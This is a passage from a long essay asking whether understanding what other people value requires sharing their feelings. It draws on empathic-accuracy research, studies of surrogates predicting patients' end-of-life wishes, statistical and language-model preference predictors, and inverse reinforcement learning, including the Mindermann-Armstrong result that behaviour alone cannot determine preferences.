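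The order alone doesn't show that one depends on the other. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl and still learn to walk. De Waal suggests that without the emotional part of empathy, people would find each other's feelings as baffling as the unemotional Mr Spock does in *Star Trek*. But in his account the emotional part also motivates people to help others, so it may explain why people take an interest in other minds rather than how they understand them.

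Boys with psychopathic tendencies are better evidence here than adults with brain damage. Their callousness appears early and is strongly heritable, so many of them have probably shared other people's feelings less than usual all their lives. If children needed affective empathy to learn to understand people, these boys should be well behind other children at it.

Jones and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologist Mark Dadds and his team found that callous boys under nine had trouble identifying other people's feelings, according to their parents. The team didn't find the same problem in older boys, and suggested that these boys learn to "talk the talk". This would fit the view that affective empathy speeds up learning but children can eventually manage with less of it, perhaps by listening to how people around them talk about feelings. People born blind learn much of what they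 know about colour in a similar way.

However, Dadds and colleagues compared boys of different ages rather than following the same boys over time, and they relied on parents' ratings. A boy who has learned to say the right things may seem to his parents to understand more than he does. The boys also probably had some affective empathy, which may have been enough for them to start learning to understand other people.

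### How little feeling might be enough?

The same problem limits what studies of any of these groups can prove. Understanding might require some affective empathy but not the usual amount, much as reading requires some light but is no easier by a 100-watt bulb than by a 60-watt one. People who share others' feelings half as much as most might then understand them just as well, while someone who shared none wouldn't understand them at all. Evidence from people with reduced affective empathy can't rule this out.

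The evidence on psychopathy counts against the idea that understanding rises and falls with feeling. If it did, people who share others' feelings much less than most should be much worse at reading minds. In Lockwood and colleagues' study, people with more psychopathic traits reported sharing others' feelings less but were hardly any worse at describing the triangles. Song and colleagues did find an impairment across many studies, but lower motivation or less practice could explain it as well as a lack of feeling could.

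Group averages may hide a counterexample, because a group with a small average impairment can still include people with none. Vannuscorps and colleagues addressed this problem in Moebius syndrome by looking for individuals without impairment. A similar study could look for people who show no sign of sharing others' feelings, whether in their bodies, their brains or their own reports, and ask them to work out what particular strangers care about. Finding one person who did this as well as anyone would be more informative than finding another correlation between two questionnaires.

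## Does sharing feelings make people better judges of what others want?

Most people share others' feelings to some extent, some much more than others. If affective empathy helps people understand each other, those who share more should judge more accurately, other things being equal. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory. A harder test occurs in hospitals whenever a relative has to say what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

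### How psychologists score a guess

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known measure of empathic accuracy. They film two people talking and then play the film to one of them, who stops it wherever she remembers a thought or feeling and writes it down. An observer watches the same film, paused at the same points, and writes down his guess about what she was thinking or feeling. Raters give each guess two points if it essentially matches what she wrote, one if it is similar and none if it is different. An observer who gets 12 of the 40 possible points over 20 pauses scores 30%.

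That is a respectable score. Ickes reports that strangers average about 20%, close friends and married couples average up to 35%, and hardly anyone scores above 60%.

In a second method, the person in the film moves a dial to show how good or bad she felt from moment to moment, and the observer uses a dial to estimate those feelings. The observer's score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A correlation ignores constant errors, so the score measures how well the observer follows changes in a feeling, but not whether the observer knows how strong it is. If a patient rates his pain at 4, then 6, then 8, and a nurse rates it at 2, 4 and 6, the nurse scores a perfect 1 despite being two points too low every time.

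Both methods test judgements of passing thoughts and feelings rather than of values.

### Do people who share more feelings score higher?

Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about emotional events in their lives and used the dial method to test how well observers followed their feelings. Observers who scored higher on a self-report questionnaire about affective empathy were no more accurate overall. They were more accurate only with people who described themselves as openly expressing emotion.

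This makes sense if observers can share only the feelings that others show. It also means affective empathy helps least with people who hide their feelings, such as the man on dialysis who says "I'm fine".

The result depends on questionnaires, which are poor measures of ability. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 85 studies, Murphy and Lilienfeld found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of it. Questionnaires about affective empathy may be no better at measuring how much people actually share others' feelings.

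Levenson and Ruef (1992) avoided this problem by measuring observers' physical responses. They recorded heart rate, sweating and other signs of arousal in 31 people watching married couples talk, and compared these recordings with the spouses' own. The observers whose responses tracked a spouse's most closely were the most accurate about that spouse's negative feelings. This is some of the best evidence that sharing feelings helps, but it is a correlation from a small study. Observers who pay close attention to an argument may both tense up at the right moments and recognize what a spouse is feeling, without using their own tension to judge it.

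Effort affects how accurately people judge others' feelings. Klein and Hodges (2001) found that women judged another person's feelings better than men did under some conditions, but the difference disappeared when the researchers paid both groups for accuracy. So if people who share more feelings judge better, it may be because they try harder.

Strong feelings can also give people a reason to avoid the truth. Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone (1995) had dating partners rate and discuss other people's attractiveness in front of each other. Partners who felt insecure about the relationship had the most to fear from the answers when the people being rated were attractive, and they were especially bad at reading each other's thoughts in that situation.

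### Imagining and asking

People often try to understand someone by imagining being in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested whether this works in 25 experiments. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones and lies from truth, and predicted which activities their spouses would enjoy. The researchers told some of them to take the other person's perspective. Most people expected this to help, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it, though it sometimes made people more confident.

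The instruction to imagine the other person's perspective did make participants rely less on their own views. But what they relied on instead, such as stereotypes or guesses about how the other person differed from them, was no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person beforehand improved predictions, but only imagining that person's perspective did not.

Imagining someone's perspective isn't the same as sharing their feelings, so these experiments don't test affective empathy directly, but they do test one way it might help. It is hard to see why sharing someone's feelings should work better than imagining their point of view if it gives the observer no new information about them. A feeling picked up from someone's face or voice may carry new information, as it seems to have done with the expressive people in Zaki and colleagues' films.

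### Using one's own preferences as a guide

If simulation theory is right, people use their own decision-making to predict what others want, and brain imaging gives this some support. Janowski, Camerer and Rangel (2013) scanned people while they bought DVDs for themselves or for someone else with that person's money. In both cases, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the DVD seemed worth. When participants bought for someone else, their estimate of its worth combined their own taste with what they knew of the other person's.

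The same brain area can also respond according to another person's preferences. Nicolle and colleagues (2012) had participants choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, either for themselves or for a partner whose preferences they had learned. When they chose for the partner, the area tracked what the payments were worth to the partner. In Suzuki and colleagues (2012), participants learned to predict someone else's choices. Part of this area responded to surprises in the other person's rewards much as it did to surprises in the participant's own, while regions elsewhere in the frontal lobe responded when the other person made an unexpected choice. The response to unexpected choices could help an observer correct a prediction based on their own preferences.

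A brain area can compute what something is worth without producing a feeling, so these studies support simulation more than affective empathy. They also help explain why people project their own preferences onto others, an egocentric error that simulation theorists expect.

Relying on one's own preferences can still be sensible. Suppose a proportion $p$ of people want a treatment, and an observer predicts what a stranger wants simply by giving her own answer. The chance that she is right is

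$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

because either both want it or neither does. If $p$ is 0.8, she will be right 68% of the time, well above the 50% of a coin toss. But an observer who knew that most people want the treatment, and always answered "yes", would be right 80% of the time. One's own wishes are a sample of one from the human population. They are useful to someone who knows nothing else, but a survey is better.

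When people use their own feelings to judge what others feel, passing states distort their judgment. People who are calm and comfortable have difficulty imagining how hunger, pain or fear would affect them, and people in those states have difficulty imagining how they would feel without them. The economist George Loewenstein called this the *hot-cold empathy gap*. It also affects how people judge others. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym whether hikers lost without food or water would suffer more from hunger or thirst. Before exercising, 61% said thirst, compared with 92% after exercising, when they were thirsty themselves.

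The thirsty group may well have been right about the hikers. But their thirst came from the gym, and it would have pushed them towards the same answer even if the hikers had been carrying plenty of water and no food. A feeling is evidence about another person only if that person's situation caused it or the observer is in a similar situation.

Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) asked people to judge how painful it would be for a prisoner to be kept in the cold. Those who had an arm in iced water at the time gave higher ratings than those who didn't. People who had put an arm in iced water ten minutes earlier gave about the same ratings as those who had never done so. So a past experience may do little to improve someone's judgement once the feeling has gone. A doctor who was once in severe pain, for example, may not have lasting insight into how bad it is for her patients.

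### Clinicians and pain

Doctors and nurses routinely judge patients' pain, and can check their judgements against what patients report. On average, they underestimate it. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* (Glenn, Poole and Oulton, 2020) cites a study of patients with heart disease in which nurses' ratings were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% and too high 12.4%. It also cites a review of 13 studies, which found that health professionals were more likely than patients' relatives to underestimate pain.

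Relatives may do better because they feel more, which would support the case for affective empathy, or because they know how the person normally looks and behaves. They may also rate all pain higher, which would make them look more accurate wherever people usually rate it too low.

Glenn and colleagues' own experiment has the same problem. Four volunteers held a forearm in iced water and rated their pain while a camera recorded their faces. Then 128 students rated the pain in the photographs from 0 to 10. On average they gave 1.6 to faces showing no pain, 4.1 to medium pain and 5.8 to high pain, so they got the order right but rated the worst pain lower than the volunteers had. Students who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave slightly higher ratings to medium pain (a correlation of 0.19) and high pain (0.18). They may have seen more pain in the faces, or they may just have chosen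 higher numbers.

A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to under 4% of the variation in ratings, and it might be due to chance, because the researchers tested several other traits without correcting for the number of tests. The questionnaire also measured compassion and perspective-taking more than shared feeling. The 28 students who were in pain themselves rated the faces much like everyone else. The parts of the face that students used seem to have mattered more. Students who mentioned both the eyes and the mouth rated most of the high-pain faces higher, and so more accurately, than those who gave no reason. Glenn and colleagues suggest training people to look at both, which resembles the instruction that helped SM recognise fear.

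### Relatives who speak for a patient

Predicting what a patient would want is closer to judging values than recognizing pain in a face is. The relatives who make these predictions have usually known the patient for decades and often love them. If sharing someone's feelings over many years makes a person a good judge of what they want, these relatives should predict the patient's wishes well.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. (The later stroke study has the same title.) The studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios, most of them about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time, and those the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin.

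The figure has held up fairly well. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies involving cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is wrong if chance means a coin toss, but closer to the truth if it means how often a guess based only on what most people want would be right, as the stroke study showed.

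Swiss data suggest that relatives may add little to that general knowledge. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people over 50 believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners said. On the three questions about treatment, 94.6% of participants would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped in their present state of health, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. Someone who gave the most popular answer for everybody would therefore average about 0.946 + 0.633 + 0.591 = 2.17 correct answers out of three. Participants answering for their partners averaged 1.9. They could answer "don't know", which earned no point, so some may have scored lower because they admitted uncertainty instead of guessing.

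Meier and colleagues also asked about things closer to values, such as the importance of feeling useful, not being a burden and not dying alone. On average, participants chose their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of 11 items, and correctly said whether their partner considered the item broadly important or unimportant for 8.6. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who thought so tended to be more accurate, but many were overconfident.

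People can mistake their own preferences for those of a relative. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found that people were wrong about their spouse's wishes 13% of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% in one involving physical pain, and that they projected their own preferences onto their spouse. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

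Caring about the patient can also lead surrogates to choose what they think is good for the patient rather than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review which found that families predicted better when specifically told to decide as the patient would. The son of the man on dialysis might choose another year of treatment because he wants his father to live, without concluding that his father wants it.

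Hope can distort how relatives of critically ill patients understand the facts on which they base their decisions. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* describes a study in which relatives interpreted grim prognoses too optimistically. Some said that doctors can't predict survival accurately. But as the researchers pointed out, doubt about doctors should have made some relatives too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and most of the errors were optimistic.

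None of these studies measured how much each surrogate shared the patient's feelings, so they can't show that sharing made anyone less accurate. Closeness seems to help somewhat, since several studies found that physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives did. But the studies do show that knowing and loving someone for a long time, with whatever affective empathy comes with that, isn't enough to predict their wishes with high accuracy.

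### Why doesn't talking help more?

Eyal and colleagues found that talking to someone makes predictions about them more accurate. But Shalowitz and colleagues found that earlier discussions of treatment wishes didn't make surrogates more accurate, and the 2007 study of spouses found the same.

One likely reason is that families talk in general terms, perhaps years beforehand. A daughter who has heard "I don't want to be a vegetable" still doesn't know whether her mother would accept a feeding tube for a month after a stroke. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1997 experiment in which surrogates predicted more accurately if they had listened to the patient discussing values with a member of the research team. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were also more accurate. These studies are small and conflict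 with the overall finding of the 2006 review, but they fit the idea that a conversation helps when it is recent and specific enough to supply the missing information.

### Predictors that feel nothing

A statistical model can predict a patient's wishes using data from other people, without any concern for the patient. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea dates from 2007, and the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. They proposed surveying many people about their treatment wishes, finding how those wishes vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and using the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

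The first version, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, was much cruder. It used a single rule based on American surveys, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they wouldn't want it otherwise. On scenarios from the earlier surrogate studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

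Shalowitz and colleagues left out scenarios that the surveys didn't cover, and they think the remaining ones were easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did so much better than 68%. They also had to interpret vague descriptions such as "unlikely" to recover. And surrogates and the rule can be equally accurate on average but make very different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, while a wife may know that her husband would want this. Even so, people who had known the patient for years scored no better than a rule whose only information about the patient was the diagnosis.

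*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Georg Starke and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning and survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, a second added information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, says that partners were right around 58% of the time and that many of them answered "I don't know".

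Both figures are less impressive given how many people wanted resuscitation. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey, 63.3% wanted it, so always answering "yes" would be right about 63% of the time. The best model beat that by roughly seven percentage points. The partners apparently fell below it, perhaps because "I don't know" counted as a mistake. According to Code & Cure, facts such as age and sex contributed more to the models' predictions than people's stated values did. So the models outperformed the partners mainly by better predicting what similar people tend to want, and details that distinguished one 70-year-old woman from another contributed only to a limited extent.

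Language models can use a person's past choices to predict new ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to predict 20 choices between cancer treatments from 28 others by the same patient. The treatments differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. In a separate experiment with fewer examples, it scored 53% after seeing five choices and 64% after ten. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 study of kidney transplants by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same person and 80.0% after seeing five.

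The researchers simulated these patients using statistical models fitted to real patients' answers, so nobody in the data was frightened or changed their mind halfway through. The studies show that a language model can work out from a few choices how someone trades survival against other things, but they don't show that it can do so for a man who says "I'm fine". GPT-4 is also well behind current language models, so its scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

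Brian Earp and colleagues want to go further and train a personalised predictor on a patient's digital traces. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they are still working on a full prototype. They propose testing it with hypothetical scenarios, as researchers test surrogates. They would also study people who had lost capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what those people said shortly before losing it and, if they recovered, afterwards.

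Marchegiani thinks such a predictor would be either unnecessary or unhelpful, and instead proposes a system that searches the patient's digital traces and shows the family relevant passages word for word, with their date and context. The family could then see whether a remark about life support was a joke, a distinction that might be lost when a model learns from the text.

The predictors are evidence that affective empathy doesn't give people a large advantage in predicting treatment wishes. They don't yet refute the claim that accurate inference requires affective empathy, because no study has shown that they accurately predict what unusual individuals want.

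### What accuracy leaves out

Some critics think this comparison misses the point of having surrogates. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) likens the studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that we learn little from them about how surrogates actually decide. At a bedside, relatives talk to doctors, learn new facts and reconsider over several days. They might do better there than on a questionnaire, or worse because they are exhausted and grieving.

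Patients also want more from a surrogate than a correct prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes earlier findings that patients want to receive the treatments they would choose, but also want to spare their families distress and keep their families involved. Most of the experienced surrogates interviewed for that study supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy, but they wanted to make the final decision themselves. A woman might sensibly prefer her husband to decide for her even if she knew a computer would be right more often.

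Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox make a related objection to personalised predictors, arguing that respecting patients means understanding the personal reasons behind their wishes, which takes experience of a relationship with them. Earp and colleagues reply that it depends on what "understanding" means. A language model might follow someone's reasons well enough to apply them to a new case, but it probably couldn't have the subjective feeling of seeing how they fit together. If respect requires that feeling, a machine can't provide it. But this objection concerns what patients are owed, and it could be true even if the machine predicted every wish correctly.

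Another objection is that the patients' treatment wishes everyone is trying to predict often change, sometimes after a single conversation. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making*, 37.2% of hospital patients in the comparison group chose not to be resuscitated. Patients whose doctors used an approach that included discussing the likely outcomes were 1.37 times as likely to choose this, which would be about half of them, and they felt less uncertain about the decision. A surrogate who correctly predicted a patient's answer before that discussion might have been wrong after it.

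People can change their end-of-life preferences even without new medical facts. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five scenarios to train an AI agent to make end-of-life decisions for them. During the training, nine changed at least one preference they had given the agent. After the fourth scenario, one participant sharply lowered the settings for both pain and cost trade-offs, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life.

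This instability limits how accurate any predictor can be, whether or not it feels anything. It also makes a 68% score harder to interpret, because some of the surrogates' "mistakes" may be correct predictions of what the patient would have said after more thought. For example, a daughter might answer "no" because her father has always ended up refusing treatment once he understood it. If he had ticked "yes" that morning, her answer would be marked wrong, even though it may reflect his values better than his own answer did.

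## Can values be read from behaviour without human-like assumptions?

Suppose a father ticks "yes" in the morning and his daughter later answers "no" for him. She is treating his tick as a mistake, though nothing about the tick itself shows that it was one. She is assuming something about which of his choices reflect what he cares about and which are mistakes. A machine that learns what people want by watching them needs the same kind of assumption. If only a mind that shares other people's feelings could supply it, accurate inference would require affective empathy.

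### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to use someone's behaviour to learn what they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which is a formal statement of how good each outcome is for an agent, and a program learns to behave in ways that earn a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer records what someone does in a range of situations and assumes a planner, which is a rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer then looks for a reward function that this planner would have turned into the recorded behaviour.

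Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions that a machine could act on. A machine could copy what people do instead, but a reward function often describes the same behaviour much more briefly, and the machine can apply it in situations nobody has demonstrated. Engineers have used rewards learned from demonstrations to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

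Early methods looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by a clear margin. People aren't that consistent, so most researchers now assume that they are noisily rational. On this assumption, people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of choosing an action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

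where $Q(a)$ is the action's value to the person, counting its later consequences, and $\beta$ is their degree of rationality. If $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. If it is negative, they tend to choose what is worse for them.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose a man who is offered cake or fruit takes the cake 80% of the time. He is four times as likely to choose cake, so

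$$\beta\,(Q_{\text{cake}} - Q_{\text{fruit}}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

His choices fix the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value, but not either one separately. At least three explanations fit equally well.

- $\beta = 1$, and cake is better for him than fruit by 1.39.
- $\beta = 0.5$, and cake is better for him by 2.77. He likes it more but chooses more carelessly.
- $\beta = -1$, and fruit is better for him by 1.39. He tends to pick the wrong one.

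Suppose a helper has one slice of cake left, and cake is better than fruit by 2 for another guest. If $\beta$ is 1, the slice should go to the other guest. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it should go to the man. If $\beta$ is −1, the man should have fruit even if there is plenty of cake.

The first two explanations differ only in scale. Scale matters when the helper compares the man with somebody else, and it can also matter when the helper compares the man's own choices, because people don't take the same care over everything. If he also chooses one treatment over another 80% of the time, but with a $\beta$ of 2 because he thinks hard about his health, the treatments differ in value by only 0.69. An observer who assumed the same $\beta$ for puddings and treatments would conclude that both choices mattered equally to him.

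Watching the man for longer won't rule out the third explanation. If an observer reverses the sign of $\beta$ and of every value, each product $\beta Q$ stays the same, and so do all predictions about his choices. People often think that a single habit goes against someone's own wishes, such as eating cake while trying to give up sugar, though it would be strange to think this about his whole life. Noise can't explain such habits well, because random slips wouldn't keep going the same way. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that a man loves cake even if he regrets eating it every evening.

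### What more observation can settle

Some of the ambiguity has nothing to do with irrationality. Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't fully recover the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the reason. Give each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward for taking action $a$ there from $r(s,a)$ to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

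where $s'$ is the next situation, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is as if someone charged the person an entrance fee for each room and paid it back with interest once they were inside. The fees and refunds cancel, so the person behaves as before, and no amount of data about their behaviour can distinguish $r'$ from $r$.

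The difference matters when the world changes. If a door now leads to a different room, the refund no longer matches the fee, and a helper relying on $r'$ could send people to the wrong place. Observing people in several environments can solve this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments work differently enough, a learned reward function will carry over to new ones even if the observer hasn't identified it exactly.

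Other researchers have settled for less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a person responding to another player's strategy. Observing only one fixed pair of strategies can make that person's rewards impossible to recover, so the paper looks for a reward function that would produce nearly the same responses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods that allowed for human error assumed people's ways of behaving stay fixed. The volunteers who changed their end-of-life preferences while training an AI agent would violate that assumption.

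These results depend on having the right planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that with the wrong planner, the method still recovers a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Perhaps the observer could work out the planner from behaviour as well. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that behaviour alone isn't enough. They give the observer every advantage. She already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $R$ for the reward function and $p$ for the planner. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if

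$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$ proves this.

So an observer could suppose that the man on dialysis wants to live as long as possible, to die tonight, or to play professional football. All three fit his behaviour if his planner makes him say "I'm fine" and stop mentioning his garden regardless of what he wants.

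Most of the paper is about why Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that scientists normally use to avoid absurd ones, fails to rule out this planner. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They then construct three explanations that nobody would accept.

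- *Greedy.* The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward. They want to do exactly what they do.
- *Reversed.* The person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the smallest reward. They do the opposite of what they want, without fail.
- *Indifferent.* The reward is always 0. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.

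A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these three explanations. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how biased people are and in which situations. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

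Mindermann and Armstrong argue that sensible explanations are more complex, but they don't prove it. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest description. But even if their conjecture is wrong, any sensible explanation has a reversed version that is almost as simple. In this version, the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again, which produces the same behaviour and adds only a line or two of code. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone is pursuing what they want or avoiding it.

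Whatever a helper does, some reward function is consistent with everything it has seen and makes its actions at least half as bad as the worst it could have taken.

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, shows how the problem arises in a successful piece of research. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues simulated people walking to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or a doughnut shop, and tried to infer both what they liked and how they planned. Some were "naive", meaning that they would set out for one place without foreseeing that a nearby doughnut shop would divert them. The method worked well, but the researchers had allowed only six planners, none of them perverse. Even so, some results took the form "either this person's choices are very noisy or they are naive", so the data narrowed down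 the combination of planner and reward function, but not the reward function by itself.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so an observer has to get the rest from somewhere else. Mindermann and Armstrong call this extra information *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

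### Speech is behaviour too

The observer faces the same problem when asking people what they want, because a policy covers everything a person would do, including everything they would say. If the man says "I want to stop dialysis", the greedy explanation is that he wants to say those words, and the reversed explanation is that he would hate to stop. To learn anything from his answer, or from a time trade-off, the observer has to assume that people usually say what they want.

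It is reasonable to assume that people's accounts of themselves are true, and an observer doesn't need to feel anything to assume it. But they aren't always true, since people sometimes say "I'm fine" when they aren't. Mindermann and Armstrong give two further reasons for doubt. The order of questions in a survey can change what people say they value, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

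The theorem is less of a problem if a value is something a person would stand by on reflection. An observer who knew the man's whole policy would know what he would say after thinking it over for a month with all the facts. Counting that answer as his value is a normative assumption, but the definition already includes it. The observer still has to decide how much time and which facts are enough, and whether a conversation changed his mind by informing him or by wearing him down. Philosophers have proposed ways to decide such questions, but Mindermann and Armstrong describe the proposals as underdefined and disputed.

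### How people manage anyway

People judge each other's wants all day, and for simple things they mostly agree. If the theorem applies to every observer, it applies to them too. Armstrong takes up this puzzle in *Is my result wrong*. His answer is that people share a set of normative assumptions because they share what he calls an empathy module, a part of the mind that estimates what others want from how they behave. Suppose Hana and Jan both watch Karl. Write $E_H$ and $E_J$ for their empathy modules, $h_K$ for Karl's behaviour as others see it, and $\check{h}_K$ for the same history as Karl knows it from the inside, including his deliberations. Armstrong's claim is that

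$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

Hana, Jan and Karl himself all reach roughly the same view of what Karl wants. A second module uses that view to predict what Karl will do. The two modules evolved together, so it isn't surprising that the predictions are good.

The "empathy" in Armstrong's argument is cognitive empathy. The module estimates what Karl wants, and the argument would hold even if neither Hana nor Jan felt anything. Armstrong does think the module draws on the observer's own mind. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he suggests that reusing people's own goals to predict others was easier to evolve than a separate system, an idea close to simulation theory.

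Nobody has tested the claim in this form. Surrogates often mispredicted patients' choices, so the agreement may be weaker than the formula implies. The modules, if they exist, seem to work best on things that nearly everyone wants.

Armstrong has three worries about giving such a module to an AI system.

The first is that nobody knows how to write it down. People can easily tell a slip from a preference, just as they can easily recognise a face or follow a joke, but such skills are often the hardest to program. A commenter replied that people can't write down how they recognise cats either, yet machines learned to do it from pictures. Armstrong accepted that similar methods might work for understanding people if the machines had suitable data. The theorem implies that recordings of behaviour alone wouldn't be suitable.

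Armstrong's second worry is that the modules work only in typical situations and may fail if people alter their own minds or merge with machines. He uses "typical" very broadly. He counts seventh-century China as typical compared with all the minds that could exist, though he thinks modern people would find the crew in *Star Trek* easier to understand.

The third is that the modules differ somewhat between people and cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's character and Indians by the circumstances. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the man has stopped mentioning his garden because of what he wants or because of where he is.

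### Is suffering a matter of interpretation?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to adopt, not a fact about the person. They feel like a fact because humans all adopt much the same interpretation. He says an AI system that could predict and manipulate people perfectly, yet concluded that they are fully rational, "would not be wrong."

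A reader called Veedrac disagreed. Veedrac accepted that a reward function is an arbitrary way of putting numbers on preferences, but thought the preferences themselves are real. Similarly, a temperature scale can arbitrarily give hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. On this view, Veedrac's preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is a fact about the world, and anyone who denies it is mistaken. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe people as having any particular preferences. Veedrac then asked whether this would still be true of a superintelligent observer who had worked out by analysis how felt experience works, since that observer would know that people really do like some things and suffer from others.

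Veedrac seems to be right that this would be new evidence. The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, and felt experience isn't behaviour. If the observer knew that the man enjoys cake and is miserable eating fruit, it could reject $\beta = -1$. That leaves open whether an observer could learn this by analysis alone, without ever having felt anything. Mary's story raises the same question about colour.

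But knowing what someone enjoys isn't the same as knowing what they value. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette and still want to quit, and a woman may believe she was right to spend years caring for a difficult parent, though it gave her little pleasure. From facts about liking and suffering, the observer could work out whether a person's simplest wants are to get something or to avoid it, but much of what the person values would still be unknown.

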